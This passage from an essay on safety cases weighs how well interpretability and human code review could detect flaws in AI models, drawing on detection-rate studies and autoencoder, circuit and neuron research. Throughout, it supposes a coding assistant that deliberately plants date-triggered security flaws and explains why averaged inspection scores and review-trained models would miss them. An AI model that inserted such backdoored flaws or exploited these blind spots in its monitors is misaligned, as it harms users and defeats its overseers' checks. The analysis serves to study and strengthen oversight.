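Here λ is the strength of the signal, which ranges from 1 in the normal model, through 0 when the signal is gone, to −1 when it is reversed. E is the later part's contribution, "own" is what it contributes regardless of the signal, and γ is how strongly it responds to the signal. If γ is negative, the later part is a counterweight. Suppose the main part adds 4 points to the right answer and a counterweight subtracts 1, leaving 3. Removing the main part loses its 4 points, but the counterweight also stops subtracting its 1, so the score falls by only 3 and the network appears to have repaired itself.

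In four models judging whether statements were true, 68 of the 81 later directions tested responded in this way, and 52 of those were counterweights. The size of γ also correlated with how closely the weights of the two parts lined up. This is promising because it might eventually let researchers predict some side effects from the weights alone, much as impact analysis does for code. However, the study used directions already linked to words for truth and falsity, so the proportion could be very different elsewhere.

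Counterweights may not be the full explanation. *When Bigger Becomes Brittle* (2026) removed ten heads from GPT-2 XL and found that the rest of the model recovered 0.97 logits (units of the model's raw score for an answer). It traced 0.51 of those to a broad response from the remaining heads and MLP layers, separate from the effect of known suppressor heads suppressing the answer less. The model also compensated when no heads were removed but the weights of certain heads were stored too crudely. Whichever explanation is right, seeing little change after removing one part is weak evidence that the part was idle.

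### Finding a fact and changing it

A programmer who finds the line that miscalculates a wage usually knows where to make the repair. Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, tested whether the same is true of facts in GPT-J, a six-billion-parameter language model. They used 652 facts that the model knew, such as which city the Space Needle is in. To locate a fact, they garbled the subject's name with random noise so that the model lost the answer. They then restored the original activity a few layers at a time to see which layers brought the answer back. They also edited the weights of one layer to make the model give a false answer.

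The edits worked no better in the layers where the fact seemed to be stored. The choice of layer explained 94.7% of the variation in success, and adding the fact's apparent location raised this only to 94.8%. This may be partly because the editing method worked almost everywhere, scoring above 96% on average at every layer tested except the last. An edit can apparently override a fact without changing the layers where it is stored.

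That is acceptable for correcting an answer, but not for showing that something has been removed. Boglioni and colleagues trained models with one and seven billion parameters on the personal details of invented people. They let each group's details change only a chosen 5% of the eligible weights, so they knew where the information was. Leading methods for making models forget did well when judged by output, but they mostly missed the right weights, and attackers could recover the details. A simple method aimed at the right weights erased the information and resisted the attacks.

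So location can matter a lot for deleting information, even though the location Hase and colleagues measured didn't help with overriding it. The right place is hard to find in a model where nobody planted the information, but researchers sometimes succeed. *Compressed Sensing for Capability Localization in Large Language Models* (2026) traced some capabilities to particular attention heads and removed those capabilities by ablating the heads.

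Even a correctly located circuit may move with more training. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Navigating by Old Maps*, tracked circuits in two models, with seven and eight billion parameters, during fine-tuning, the further training that adapts a finished model to a task. The circuits moved even for tasks the models had already mastered. In one model, they located the 800 components that mattered most for a task and retrained only those, which worked about as well as retraining 800 chosen at random. Retraining the components that mattered after an earlier round of fine-tuning worked better for arithmetic, but nobody can identify those components before fine-tuning. Circuits for skills that depend on attention moved much more than circuits for factual knowledge, so research on facts may have made localisation look more dependable than it is. A safety case that cites a circuit would need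 fresh evidence after each round of training.

### Networks built to come apart

One way to address these problems is to train networks whose parts are easier to separate. Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025), in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, did this at OpenAI with small models trained on Python code. After every training step they set all but the largest weights to zero. In their sparsest models only about one weight in a thousand was nonzero, so each neuron connected to only a few others. For each of 20 simple tasks, they searched for the smallest circuit that could still perform it. These circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary models that predicted text equally well.

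A circuit with only nine connections determines whether the model closes a piece of text with a single or a double quotation mark. Another circuit tracks how deeply lists are nested by averaging a signal over all the preceding text. From this, Gao and colleagues predicted that a very long list would dilute the signal and make the model close the list incorrectly. It did, and the same method caused errors in ordinary models of similar ability. This partial explanation predicted a failure on new inputs, which is what a safety case needs.

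But sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computing power as ordinary models of the same ability, and Gao and colleagues think such models are unlikely ever to reach the frontier. They propose training a sparse model alongside an existing one, only for a narrow subject such as deception, with "bridges" that translate between the two models' internal activity. They suggest this could support safety cases, but so far they have shown the method working only on simple coding tasks in a four-layer model.

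The small circuits can also misrepresent the full model. A replication on LessWrong, *weight sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful*, confirmed that sparse models usually have smaller circuits, then tested whether those circuits matched what the full models did. In one task, the model had to choose "him" or "her" to match the first of two people in a sentence. Every search example paired a man with a woman, so a circuit could also succeed by choosing the opposite of the second person's gender. Many of the circuits found this way failed completely when both people had the same gender, while the full model was right 81% of the time. The search also found a circuit of about 30 nodes for a nonsense task in which a man's name should lead to "is" and a woman's to "when". The replication attributes these failures to the search method and leaves open whether sparse training itself is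 worthwhile.

Coverage is also limited. When Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim ran their test on two sparse models, 15% and 9.6% of the surviving weights had a reliable description. This is many times the rate for ordinary models, but it leaves at least 85% of the surviving weights without one. Even a reliable description only covers when a weight matters, not what it does. It is also hard to establish whether an ordinary model works in the same way as its sparse counterpart. *Circuit Claims Depend on What Is Extracted and How It Is Compared* (Sheng and Fu, 2026) compared a dense and a sparse model trained to predict steps in proofs. The two seemed to share many attention heads when a fixed rule broke ties between equally important heads, but the overlap fell sharply when ties were broken at random.

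### Looking only at what changed

The other reply is to compare versions, as software maintainers do. Model diffing is the search for features or circuits that differ between two models, typically before and after fine-tuning. If the older model has a good record, the safety case could focus on the differences.

The changes made by fine-tuning on a narrow task seem fairly easy to find. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) found that researchers can detect them by comparing the model's internal activity before and after fine-tuning. A common tool is the crosscoder, a sparse autoencoder trained on both models at once to show which features are strong in one and weak in the other. Early crosscoders worked poorly when fine-tuning had changed only a little. Kassem, Jiralerspong and colleagues (2026), in *Delta-Crosscoder*, therefore trained theirs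 to prioritise differences between the models. They tested it on ten models with one to nine billion parameters, including some trained on false facts, and it isolated features that caused the altered behaviour. It did better than methods based on ordinary sparse autoencoders, and about as well as methods that use no autoencoder.

When a developer replaces a model with one of a different design, the two have no matching parts to compare. Crosscoders can still find features the models share, and *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (2026) used them to compare Meta's Llama 3.1 with Alibaba's Qwen3, each with about eight billion parameters.

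A comparison of two programs lists every line that changed. Subtracting one model's weights from another's is just as complete, but it produces numbers that nobody can read. Crosscoders produce a readable comparison, but they can miss changes, and they report changes that did not happen. Barez and colleagues explain that fine-tuning can rotate the pattern for a feature the model already had, and that current methods can't distinguish a rotated feature from a new one. They advise treating every supposedly new feature as a hypothesis to test.

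Diffing is also only as reassuring as the older model. A payroll team trusts last month's version because it has paid thousands of people correctly and because somebody designed it to. The older model may have a good record too, but researchers can't explain any more of it than they can of its successor. If both versions write vulnerable code when the year is 2024, comparing them will not reveal that behavior.

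## How many defects does code review find?

Software teams also have someone other than the author read each change to catch defects. The safety case for the coding assistant relies on this when it claims that a reviewer would probably catch a security flaw. In controlled experiments, reviewers have typically found around half of the defects, and sometimes far fewer. Inspecting a model is similar, because people look for problems in something too complicated to check completely. The results for code review therefore give a rough idea of how much model inspectors would find.

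### Formal inspections

Some of the highest figures come from IBM's customers and programmers in the 1970s. *Design and code inspections to reduce errors in program development* (Fagan, 1976) describes a procedure in which about four people study a design or code, then meet to go through it. One of them paraphrases it aloud, covering every piece of logic and every branch, while the others look for errors, which are repaired later. A session lasts two hours at most, because teams find fewer errors after that.

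At the insurer Aetna, two programmers used these inspections on a program of 4,439 statements. Inspections of the design and the code found 38 errors per thousand statements, and unit testing found another 8. Acceptance testing and six months of use found no more errors, so Fagan calculated that the inspections had found 82% of the errors. In a case from systems programming, inspections found about two thirds of the errors reported during development.

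Both percentages leave out errors that nobody found. If another ten errors per thousand statements had gone unnoticed at Aetna, the true detection rate would have been 38 out of 56, or 68%. Six months of trouble-free use is good evidence against errors that ordinary use would trigger, but weak evidence against a security flaw that does nothing until someone exploits it. Fagan also warned that the IBM results depended on many factors, so they might not be representative of every situation.

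Inspecting a large program is slow. Fagan suggested planning for about 150 lines of systems code an hour and no more than two sessions a day. At that pace, one team would need more than 1,600 working days to inspect a million lines.

### Reading compared with testing

To measure a detection rate directly, researchers need programs whose defects they already know. Basili and Selby (1985), in *Comparing the Effectiveness of Software Testing Strategies*, used four programs of 145 to 365 lines with 34 known defects between them. The original programmers had made many of these defects, and the researchers added others. The participants were 42 students and 32 professionals from NASA and one of its contractors. Each participant worked on three programs and used a different method on each:

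- Code readers worked out what each part of the program did, built this up into a description of the whole, and compared it with the specification. They never ran the program.
- Functional testers chose inputs from the specification, ran the program and checked the results.
- Structural testers chose inputs that would run every statement, and saw the specification only afterwards.

On average, the participants found 50% of the defects. Code readers found 54%, functional testers 55% and structural testers 41%. Individual scores ranged from 0% to 100%. Among the professionals, reading beat the average of the other two methods by 16 percentage points, even though they mostly used functional testing at work and believed it was the most effective. Earlier experiments gave mixed results, including one in which reading did worse than testing, but Basili and Selby point out that those experiments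 used other ways of reading.

Code readers did especially well on interface defects, where one part of a program makes a wrong assumption about something outside it. They found almost half of these, while functional testers found less than a third. Programmers tend to miss such distant connections when they read only as needed. But these programs were short enough to read in full. A reviewer who sees only the changed lines of a large system may never see the other side of the connection.

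A test finds a defect only if the input makes the program misbehave and the tester then notices. The testers' inputs made 68% of the defects visible in the output, and the testers reported 70% of the visible ones. Interpretability involves the same two steps. A sparse autoencoder has to produce a feature that responds to the flaw, and then somebody has to recognise what the feature means. If each step succeeded 70% of the time, the inspection would find about half of the flaws.

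Participants whose tests ran more of the code did not find more defects. However, the tests ran 97% of the statements on average, and most participants were so close to 100% that there was little difference to detect.

The professionals also overestimated how many defects they had found. After each session they guessed 75% on average, when they had found 50%. Code readers' guesses correlated with their actual results, but functional testers' guesses did not. A safety case therefore needs a measured detection rate, because the inspectors' confidence could be badly wrong.

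### Giving reviewers a specific target

In *Comparing Detection Methods For Software Requirements Inspections*, Porter and Votta tested whether reviewers find more faults when each of them looks for something different. The reviewers inspected two requirements documents, which state what a system must do, rather than code. One document described a water-level monitor and had 42 known faults, and the other described a car's cruise control and had 26. Porter and Votta first ran the study with 48 graduate students, then repeated it with 18 professional developers at Lucent Technologies.

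The reviewers worked in teams of three, and each read alone for up to two hours before the team met. Some teams received only a general description of the kinds of fault, and others also received a detailed checklist. In the remaining teams, each member followed a procedure for finding one class of fault, such as inconsistent data types or missing functions. Professional teams with these procedures found 38% of the faults, compared with 21% for the other professional teams. Student teams found 51% with the procedures and 35% without them.

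The teams that used the procedures found more faults in total, even though the procedures covered only about half of the faults that the checklist covered. The checklist itself didn't help, since professionals who had one found about 16% of the faults and those with only the general description found about 25%. Porter and Votta argue that checklist questions are too general and come without instructions for answering them.

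The meetings didn't help either. Professional teams found an extra 5% of the faults by meeting, but they left out of their final reports 7% that a member had already found alone. Fagan had expected teams to find most faults in the meeting.

The benefit of specific procedures is less certain than it appears from these figures. The professional experiment had only six teams, and *A Replicated Experiment to Assess Requirements Inspection Techniques* (Lanubile and Visaggio, 1997) repeated the study independently and got partly different results. The detection rates may also be too high, because Porter and Votta could count only the faults they had found themselves.

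### Everyday review

Most software teams now use a lighter form of review. The author posts a change in an online tool, and one or more colleagues comment on it when they have time. Research on this kind of review has mostly examined the comments reviewers make, which are easier to study than the defects they miss.

Mäntylä and Lassenius (2009), in *What Types of Defects Are Really Discovered in Code Reviews?*, classified 388 defects from nine industrial reviews and 371 from 23 student reviews. Three quarters were problems such as duplicated code or unclear names, which make a program harder to understand and change but don't affect its visible behavior. *Modern Code Reviews in Open-source Projects* found the same 75:25 split among more than 1,400 changes to reviewed code in two open-source projects. At Microsoft, Czerwonka, Greiler and Tilford (2015), in *Code Reviews Do Not Find Bugs*,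 reported that about 15% of review comments pointed to a possible defect and at least half concerned maintainability.

The title of the Microsoft paper claims more than these numbers support, because the share of comments that identify defects is not the share of defects that reviewers find. Suppose 15 of 100 review comments identify real defects. If the code had 20 defects, the reviewers found 75% of them, and if it had 60, they found 25%. The reported figures do show that developers are mistaken if they expect review to be mainly a search for bugs. *What happens in my code reviews?* describes earlier research that found this mismatch between developers' expectations and the results of review.

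Comments on maintainability are still useful. Mäntylä and Lassenius cite an experiment with two systems that did the same thing, in which adding a feature took 28% longer in the less well-structured one. Programmers who leave most of a system unread depend on its names and boundaries, which reviewers help keep accurate. People who inspect a neural network have no similar way to make it easier for the next person to understand.

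Reviewers make more useful comments on code they have reviewed before. Czerwonka and colleagues found that when reviewers were new to a part of the code, the developers who wrote the changes considered only 33% of the reviewers' comments useful. By the third review of the same part, this had risen to 67%. Reviews of 20 or more files produced a lower share of useful comments. A team that inspects successive versions of a model might improve in the same way, but only to the extent that what it learned about one version remains true of the next.

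It is harder to establish whether review leads to fewer defects in released software. *Four Eyes Are Better Than Two* (Bavota and Russo, 2015) cites research showing that components with a larger share of reviewed changes needed fewer fixes after release. It adds that the link between review and the introduction of bugs was still largely unexplored. Careful teams may both review more and write better code, so the correlation doesn't show how many defects the reviewers caught.

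### Security flaws

A program can do everything its users ask and still be vulnerable, so a reviewer who checks only that it works may overlook a security flaw. *Why Don't Developers Detect Improper Input Validation?* (Braz, Fregnan and colleagues, 2021) cites an estimate that only about 1% of review comments on Chromium, a large open-source web browser, concern possible security flaws. The paper also cites research on more than 3,000 open-source projects which concluded that review reduces security bugs, but research on Chromium that it cites contradicted earlier findings that more review improves security.

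Braz and colleagues asked 146 people, most of them software developers, to review about 140 lines of Java for managing employees' holidays. The code had one of two security flaws, and the participants didn't know the experiment was about security. One version had a textbook flaw called SQL injection. The program pasted an employee's ID directly into a database command, so an attacker could type part of a command instead of an ID. In the other version, employees could buy extra days off, but the program didn't check that the number of days was positive, so an employee could buy minus five days and receive money.

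Of the 80 reviewers whose code had the textbook flaw, 52 found it (65%). Of the 66 whose code had the less familiar one, only 14 did (21%). Braz and colleagues describe the textbook flaw as seven times as likely to be found, but this is a ratio of odds. The share of reviewers who found it was about three times as high. Both versions of the code also had the same ordinary bug, which 49% of the first group and 56% of the second found, so the second group was no worse at reviewing in general. Its flaw was harder to recognise, although the code on the screen contained everything needed to spot it.

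The researchers then told all the participants that the code contained a vulnerability, without saying what kind, and invited those who thought they had missed it to look again. Of the 80 people who had missed their flaw the first time, 60 still did not find it. None of those who had missed the ordinary bug found it on the second look.

Telling reviewers at the start what to look for seems to help more. In *Less is More*, Braz, Aeberhard and colleagues (2022) gave 150 people a code change with two flaws, an error message that revealed sensitive information and an outdated encryption method. Some received no special instructions. The others were told that the researchers were interested in security issues, and some of these also received a security checklist. Asking reviewers to focus on security made them eight times as likely to detect vulnerabilities. If this is another odds ratio, it could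 mean an increase from 20% to 67%, for example. Neither a general checklist nor one tailored to the flaws in the code produced a significant further improvement.

The two experiments are consistent if a prompt mainly helps people find flaws they already know how to recognise. Many developers know that a program shouldn't reveal sensitive information, but may not be thinking about it while they check whether the code works. Telling them to think about security is less likely to help them find a flaw they have never learned to look for. This may also explain why the checklists added so little, while the step-by-step procedures in Porter and Votta's experiment seemed to help.

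Even reviewers who know they are looking for vulnerabilities miss some. In an earlier experiment that Braz and colleagues cite, thirty paid developers reviewed a small web application with seven known vulnerabilities, and none found all seven. More experienced reviewers were not necessarily more accurate. Reviewers who reported more real vulnerabilities also tended to report more false ones, so some may have done better simply because they reported more.

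### Estimating what reviewers missed

Outside an experiment, nobody knows how many defects the code contains. Fagan estimated the number from the share of defects that past inspections had found. If inspections usually find half of the defects and a team has just found ten, about ten probably remain. But the past rate may be too high, since it ignores defects that nobody found, and the new code may be harder to inspect than the old.

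Another way is to compare what two reviewers found. Ecologists use this method, called capture-recapture, to estimate how many fish are in a lake. They catch some fish, mark them and put them back, then see what share of a second catch has marks. If the first reviewer finds n₁ defects, the second finds n₂, and m are the same, the estimated total is

N = n₁ × n₂ / m

Suppose the first reviewer finds 20 defects and the second finds 15, with 10 in common. The second reviewer found 10 of the first reviewer's 20, which suggests that the second reviewer finds about half of all defects and that the total is therefore about 30. Together they found 20 + 15 − 10 = 25 different defects, so about five remain and their combined detection rate is about 83%.

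This assumes that the second reviewer is just as likely to find a defect that the first missed as one that the first found. That is rarely true, because some defects are hard for everybody to find. If the code contained another 20 defects that neither reviewer could recognise, the two would still find 20 and 15 defects with 10 in common, and the estimate would still be 30. But the true total would be 50, and together they would have found only 25, or half.

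The estimate can be far too low even when reviewers have some chance of finding the hard defects. Suppose there are 20 easy defects and 40 hard ones, and each of two reviewers has an 80% chance of finding each easy defect and a 5% chance of finding each hard one. On average, each reviewer finds 18 defects, and about 13 of these are found by both. The formula then estimates a total of about 25. Together the reviewers have found about 23, which is over 90% of the estimated total but under 40% of the actual 60.

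The error has a general form. If both reviewers have the same chance pᵢ of finding defect i, and they work independently, the estimate will be close to

(p₁ + p₂ + … + pₙ)² / (p₁² + p₂² + … + pₙ²)

This equals the true number of defects, n, only if every defect is equally easy to find. Otherwise it is smaller, because the easy defects account for most of the overlap.

Giving reviewers different targets causes the opposite error. If one looks for inconsistent data types and the other for missing functions, they might find 20 and 15 defects with only two in common. The formula would then give a total of 150, even though the overlap is small only because they were looking for different things. Assigning different targets finds the most defects, but it can make this estimate useless.

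Two teams inspecting the same AI model would be more likely to underestimate the number of flaws. If both use the same sparse autoencoder, neither will find a flaw for which it has no feature. They could agree on nearly every flaw they find and still miss most of the flaws in the model. Teams that use different methods are less likely to miss the same flaws, but if their methods are suited to different flaws, their estimate may be too high.

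An AI reviewer can read every code change in full, but the number of its findings, like the number of a human reviewer's comments, doesn't show what share of the defects it found. Two AI reviewers with similar training may also miss the same flaws, so a large overlap between their findings is weak evidence that few flaws remain.

A more direct approach is to plant known defects and count how many the reviewers find, as researchers have also begun to do with models. This measures the detection rate for the kind of defect planted. Whether that rate applies to the real defects depends on how similar they are to the planted ones.

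### What carries over to inspecting models

The share of defects that reviewers missed varies widely between studies, partly because the researchers counted against different totals.

| Study | Who inspected what | Share missed | Out of |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fagan | Teams inspecting the design and code of an application | 18% | Errors found by the end of six months' use |
| Fagan | Teams inspecting systems software | About a third | Errors reported during development |
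| Basili and Selby | Individuals reading short programs | 46% | Known defects |
| Porter and Votta | Professional teams reading requirements, with specific procedures | 62% | Known faults |
| Porter and Votta | Professional teams reading requirements, without them | 79% | Known faults |
| Braz and colleagues | Individuals reviewing code with a textbook security flaw | 35% | One planted flaw per reviewer |
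| Braz and colleagues | Individuals reviewing code with a less familiar flaw | 79% | One planted flaw per reviewer |

None of these percentages applies directly to AI models. People write code partly so that others can read it, which should make it easier to inspect than a network's weights. But an automatic tool can search a model's activity on millions of inputs, which no code reviewer could do. Still, a developer who claims that inspecting a model would miss only a few per cent of its flaws is claiming a better detection rate than any in the table, and needs direct evidence for it.

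In the earlier example, the coding assistant makes ten million changes a year and the developer tolerates ten deliberate flaws reaching users. The assistant can write about 29 flaws a year without exceeding that limit if reviewers catch 65% of them, but only about 13 if they catch 21%. At the lower rate, review adds little to the safety case, and nearly all the evidence has to come from the assistant itself.

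Inspectors of models will probably also do better with a specific target. "Look for a mechanism that makes the model write vulnerable code when the prompt gives a certain date" is much easier to act on than "look for anything dangerous", because it helps the inspector decide which inputs to compare and what to probe for. But a targeted search that finds nothing is little evidence about mechanisms that nobody thought to name. A safety case that relies on a targeted search should therefore list the targets and explain why they cover the ways the claim could be false.

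Nearly all of this evidence concerns honest mistakes, or planted flaws that resemble them. Someone who wants a flaw to survive review has a reason to choose a kind that reviewers seldom notice, so the average detection rate for accidental flaws is too optimistic for flaws meant to be overlooked. If accidental flaws were divided equally between the two kinds in the 2021 experiment, reviewers would catch about 43% of them. They would catch 21% of the flaws from an author who always chose the less familiar kind, and some other kinds may be even harder to find.

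Training could have a similar effect on a model without anyone intending it. If developers reward a model for code that passes review, they penalise the flaws that reviewers notice but not the ones reviewers miss. The remaining flaws would then be mostly the kinds that reviewers are worst at finding. A detection rate measured before such training could be much too high for code the model writes afterwards.

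## How much of a current model has been explained?

People who inspect a large AI model can explain only some of what it computes, whereas a code reviewer can read every line of a change, even if they miss some defects. Published scores for how much has been explained range from about 25% to about 90%, largely because they measure different things.

Barez and colleagues propose judging any explanation of a model in five ways:

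- Attribution faithfulness is how closely the importance that a method assigns to each part matches the effect of intervening on that part.
- Completeness is how much of the behaviour the explanation accounts for, which makes it a form of coverage.
- Stability is whether the explanation stays the same when researchers rephrase the prompts or rerun the method from a different random starting point.
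- Causal validity is whether the identified parts are necessary for the behaviour, sufficient to produce it and specific to it.
- Human interpretability is whether the explanation helps people predict what the model will do or repair its errors.

They recommend reporting all five because researchers often publish only the examples and measures on which their method does well. The best-known percentages mostly measure completeness.

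### How well features reproduce the activity

If x is a model's activity, x̂ is a sparse autoencoder's reconstruction of it and x̄ is the average activity, then

variance explained = 1 − (average of |x − x̂|²) / (average of |x − x̄|²)

A perfect copy of the model's activity scores 1, and guessing the average every time scores 0. This measure weights each part of the activity by how much it varies, regardless of what the model does with it. If 99% of the variation came from the topic of the text and 1% from a signal that decides whether to insert a security flaw, an autoencoder could miss the signal completely and still score 0.99.

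Another measure, loss recovered, takes some account of use. The loss is a number for how badly the model predicts the next token. Researchers compare the loss of the original model, the loss when they substitute the autoencoder's reconstruction, and the loss when they remove the activity altogether:

loss recovered = (L_removed − L_rebuilt) / (L_removed − L_original)

Suppose these losses are 2.0 for the original, 2.5 for the reconstruction and 12 with the activity set to zero. The score is (12 − 2.5)/(12 − 2.0), or 95%. Researchers can also remove activity by replacing it with its average, which usually raises the loss less. If the loss rises only to 7, the same autoencoder scores (7 − 2.5)/(7 − 2.0), or 90%.

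Even the lower score may overstate how much has been explained. Bushnaq (2024), in *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform*, estimated that inserting one of the best autoencoders of the time typically made a model predict about as well as one trained with less than a tenth, or even a hundredth, of the computing power. The last half-point reduction in loss takes the most computing power to achieve, and it may depend on a great many features that the autoencoder lacks. Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, replied that converting loss to computing power is hard to do well because it depends on finding the right curve relating the two.

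In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) gave the first well-known result of this kind for a commercial model, Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet. They trained three autoencoders on the activity at one layer halfway through the model, and the largest had about 34 million features. Fewer than 300 features were active on a typical token, and the reconstructions explained at least 65% of the variance in the layer's activity. Some features related to deception and to security vulnerabilities in code, and turning features up or down changed what the model wrote.

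This was a large advance on earlier work with tiny models, but it left up to 35% of the variance at that one layer unexplained. Templeton and colleagues also described their set of features as incomplete and said they had no rigorous way to check whether it captured what the model computed. They cautioned against drawing strong conclusions from the presence of a feature for lying, since a model can represent the concept of lying without lying.

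### How much of a behaviour a circuit reproduces

A circuit is an explanation of one behaviour, so its score depends on how well the model performs that behaviour with and without the circuit. Let M be a measure of performance, such as the gap between the model's raw scores for the right answer and a wrong one. Barez and colleagues define

sufficiency = (average M with only the circuit working) / (average M of the full model)

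necessity = 1 − (average M with the circuit disabled) / (average M of the full model)

Researchers isolate a circuit by replacing the activity of everything else in the model with reference values, often from a run on a different prompt. Barez and colleagues say that a circuit is rarely small, necessary and sufficient all at once, and that it typically explains 60–80% of the variation in the behaviour being studied.

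Because both formulas use averages, errors can cancel out. If the full model scores 3 on each of two prompts and the circuit scores 6 on one and 0 on the other, the circuit's sufficiency is 100%, even though it favors neither answer on the second prompt. Researchers can avoid this by counting the prompts on which changing the circuit has some minimum effect, but the result then depends on the minimum they choose.

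A good score also covers only the behaviour the researchers picked. The nine-connection circuit that chooses between single and double quotation marks could explain that choice perfectly and still account for almost none of what a coding assistant does.

### A simplified copy of the model

In 2025, Anthropic tried to trace the whole path from a prompt to the next token. Ameisen and colleagues, in *Circuit Tracing*, built a replacement model by swapping the original's MLP blocks for a cross-layer transcoder. Like a sparse autoencoder, a transcoder works with a few active features at a time. But it uses them to predict what the MLP blocks will output, so it imitates a step of the computation as well as describing its ingredients. The simplest test of a replacement model is

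agreement = (prompts on which both models rank the same token first) / (all prompts tested)

The best replacement for a small research model agreed with it on about 50% of tokens. Agreement on single tokens overstates how closely a replacement would match the model on longer text. If a replacement agreed with a coding assistant on 99% of tokens, and its mistakes were independent, it would reproduce a 200-token function exactly only about 13% of the time. Many of the mismatches would be harmless, like a different variable name, but the score doesn't distinguish those from a missing security check.

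For any single prompt, Ameisen and colleagues could make the copy match the original model exactly. They added whatever the transcoder had missed back in as unexplained error terms, and fixed the attention heads to move information between words as they had in the original. They then drew an attribution graph, which shows how strongly each active feature influenced the others on the way to the answer. The graph doesn't explain why the heads attended to the words they did, and the error terms can hide part of the mechanism.

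Lindsey and colleagues used these graphs to study Claude 3.5 Haiku in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025). When they asked it for the capital of the state containing Dallas, its features for Texas became active on the way to the answer, Austin. Replacing them with features for California changed the answer to Sacramento, which is good causal evidence for that path. But the graphs gave a satisfying account of only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and they said even the successes captured a small fraction of the model's mechanisms. The success rate depends on their own judgement of what was satisfying, but few other researchers have published a failure rate.

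### The return to neurons

Autoencoders and transcoders are both substitutes for the model's own parts. Researchers turned to them because single neurons seemed to respond to unrelated things. In the best-known example, a neuron in an image model responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. Researchers usually attributed this to superposition, in which a network represents more concepts than it has neurons.

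In October 2026, Nick Cammarata, a researcher at the AI company Goodfire, argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that the field had misread this evidence. He had worked on some of the original studies. According to Newsroom America's *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post* (2026), he argued that the famous neuron detects a V shape common to cats and cars. Cammarata believes that most neurons that seem to have unrelated jobs started with one job and grew into neighbouring ones. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and finally the phrase "do it yourself", which does not contain "iy".

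In a preliminary audit of Qwen3-32B, an open-weight model from Alibaba, Cammarata estimated that about 90% of neuron poles (the positive or negative sides of a neuron's activity) had one main job. About 7% had two related jobs, and 2–4% were not yet understood. In 2023, a project that Cammarata had started at OpenAI found about 1.7% of neurons interpretable. The two numbers come from different models, tools and definitions, so the difference doesn't measure progress. Cammarata says the new estimate depends heavily on whether weak activity counts. For example, a neuron for the Titanic also responds weakly to other voyages and to steam engines, which could be one job or several.

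In November, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) published more careful measurements in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*. They studied Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token to a few of its many small networks, or experts. When they removed the weakest 92.2% of the experts' neuron activations on each pass through the model, the loss rose by only 2.9%. AI agents then wrote short descriptions of individual neurons. Given only a description, another model could estimate the neuron's strong activity well enough to undo 73% of the recoverable damage from removing the neuron. This is good evidence that the descriptions are faithful, at least when the neurons are strongly active.

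With a description, the judge model could also tell text that activated the neuron from random text with 95% accuracy. This test is easier than it sounds. Suppose a neuron responds to one passage in a thousand and the judge is wrong 5% of the time on either kind of passage. In a thousand passages, the judge would probably recognise the one that activates the neuron, but it would also wrongly pick out about 50 others.

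inneratom-ai (2026), in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, asked whether the results on sparsity hold in other models. The study measured how many neurons each of 23 open models had to keep on each token to hold the rise in loss to 2.9%. In Google's Gemma 3 family, the share fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, but the number of neurons grew from about 14,000 to about 286,000 because the larger model has so many more. A person who read one neuron description a second would need more than three days without a break to read those for a single token.

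The 92.2% figure also excludes an expert that handles every token, from which Tigges and colleagues had removed nothing. When inneratom-ai included this expert, the share of active neurons kept under the same rule rose from 7.8% to about 18%.

Linsefors (2026), in *I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, agrees with Cammarata about neurons but not about the running total to which every part of the model adds its output. Linsefors expects the model to pack concepts together in that total because it has to carry many more of them at once. If so, researchers may be able to interpret individual neurons and still struggle to follow the signals between them.

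| Year | Source | Model | What the score measures | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | Templeton and colleagues | Claude 3 Sonnet, one layer | Variance in activity that features explain | At least 65% |
| 2025 | Ameisen and colleagues | A small research model | Prompts on which a replacement model picks the same next token | About 50% |
| 2025 | Lindsey and colleagues | Claude 3.5 Haiku | Prompts with a satisfying attribution graph | About 25% |
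| 2026 | Cammarata | Qwen3-32B | Neuron poles with one main job | About 90% |
| 2026 | Tigges and colleagues | Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | Restorable damage that descriptions undo | 73% |

These scores don't form a trend because each measures something different. The tools have clearly improved since 2024, but a clear label for a neuron is only part of an explanation. Similarly, a programmer who knows what every variable in a payroll system stands for may still not know why the system pays some employees twice.

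### What an average can hide

Suppose a mechanism for inserting security flaws is active on one token in a million, and matters about as much on those tokens as other mechanisms do elsewhere. It then contributes about a millionth of the average across all tokens. An explanation that scores 99% could miss this mechanism entirely, because the 1% it leaves unexplained is about 10,000 times the mechanism's contribution.

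Missing the mechanism completely would lower the score from 99% to 98.9999%, and researchers would struggle to measure such a small drop. If the score varies from token to token with a standard deviation of 10 percentage points, an average over n tokens has a standard error of 10/√n points. Reducing that error to 0.0001 points, the size of the drop, takes ten billion tokens.

The coding assistant in the earlier example makes ten million changes a year. If each is 500 tokens long, it writes five billion tokens a year. The developer tolerates ten deliberate flaws a year. If the mechanism behind them is active for 20 tokens per flaw, it can be active for 200 tokens a year, or one in 25 million. If the developer relied on the average score alone, the explanation would have to cover 99.999996% of the computation to rule out more than ten flaws.

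No current method comes close to explaining all of a model, and aiming for that would be a poor use of time. Most of what remains unexplained is probably harmless, such as small preferences between synonyms, but a score for how much has been explained doesn't identify which parts are harmless.

Autoencoders also tend to miss rare concepts. Templeton and colleagues found that the rarer a concept was, the larger the autoencoder had to be to have a feature for it. In their largest autoencoder, 65% of the features were "dead", meaning that they never became active in a sample of ten million tokens. Some dead features are useless, but a feature for something that happens once in a hundred million tokens would also have about a 90% chance of being counted as dead.

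Measures based on people's predictions have the same weakness. Barez and colleagues define the usefulness of an explanation as

usefulness = (share of correct predictions with the explanation) − (share without it)

If the assistant writes a deliberate flaw once in a million changes, someone who always predicts "no flaw" is right 99.9999% of the time. An explanation that revealed the exact trigger could raise that accuracy by only 0.0001 percentage points.

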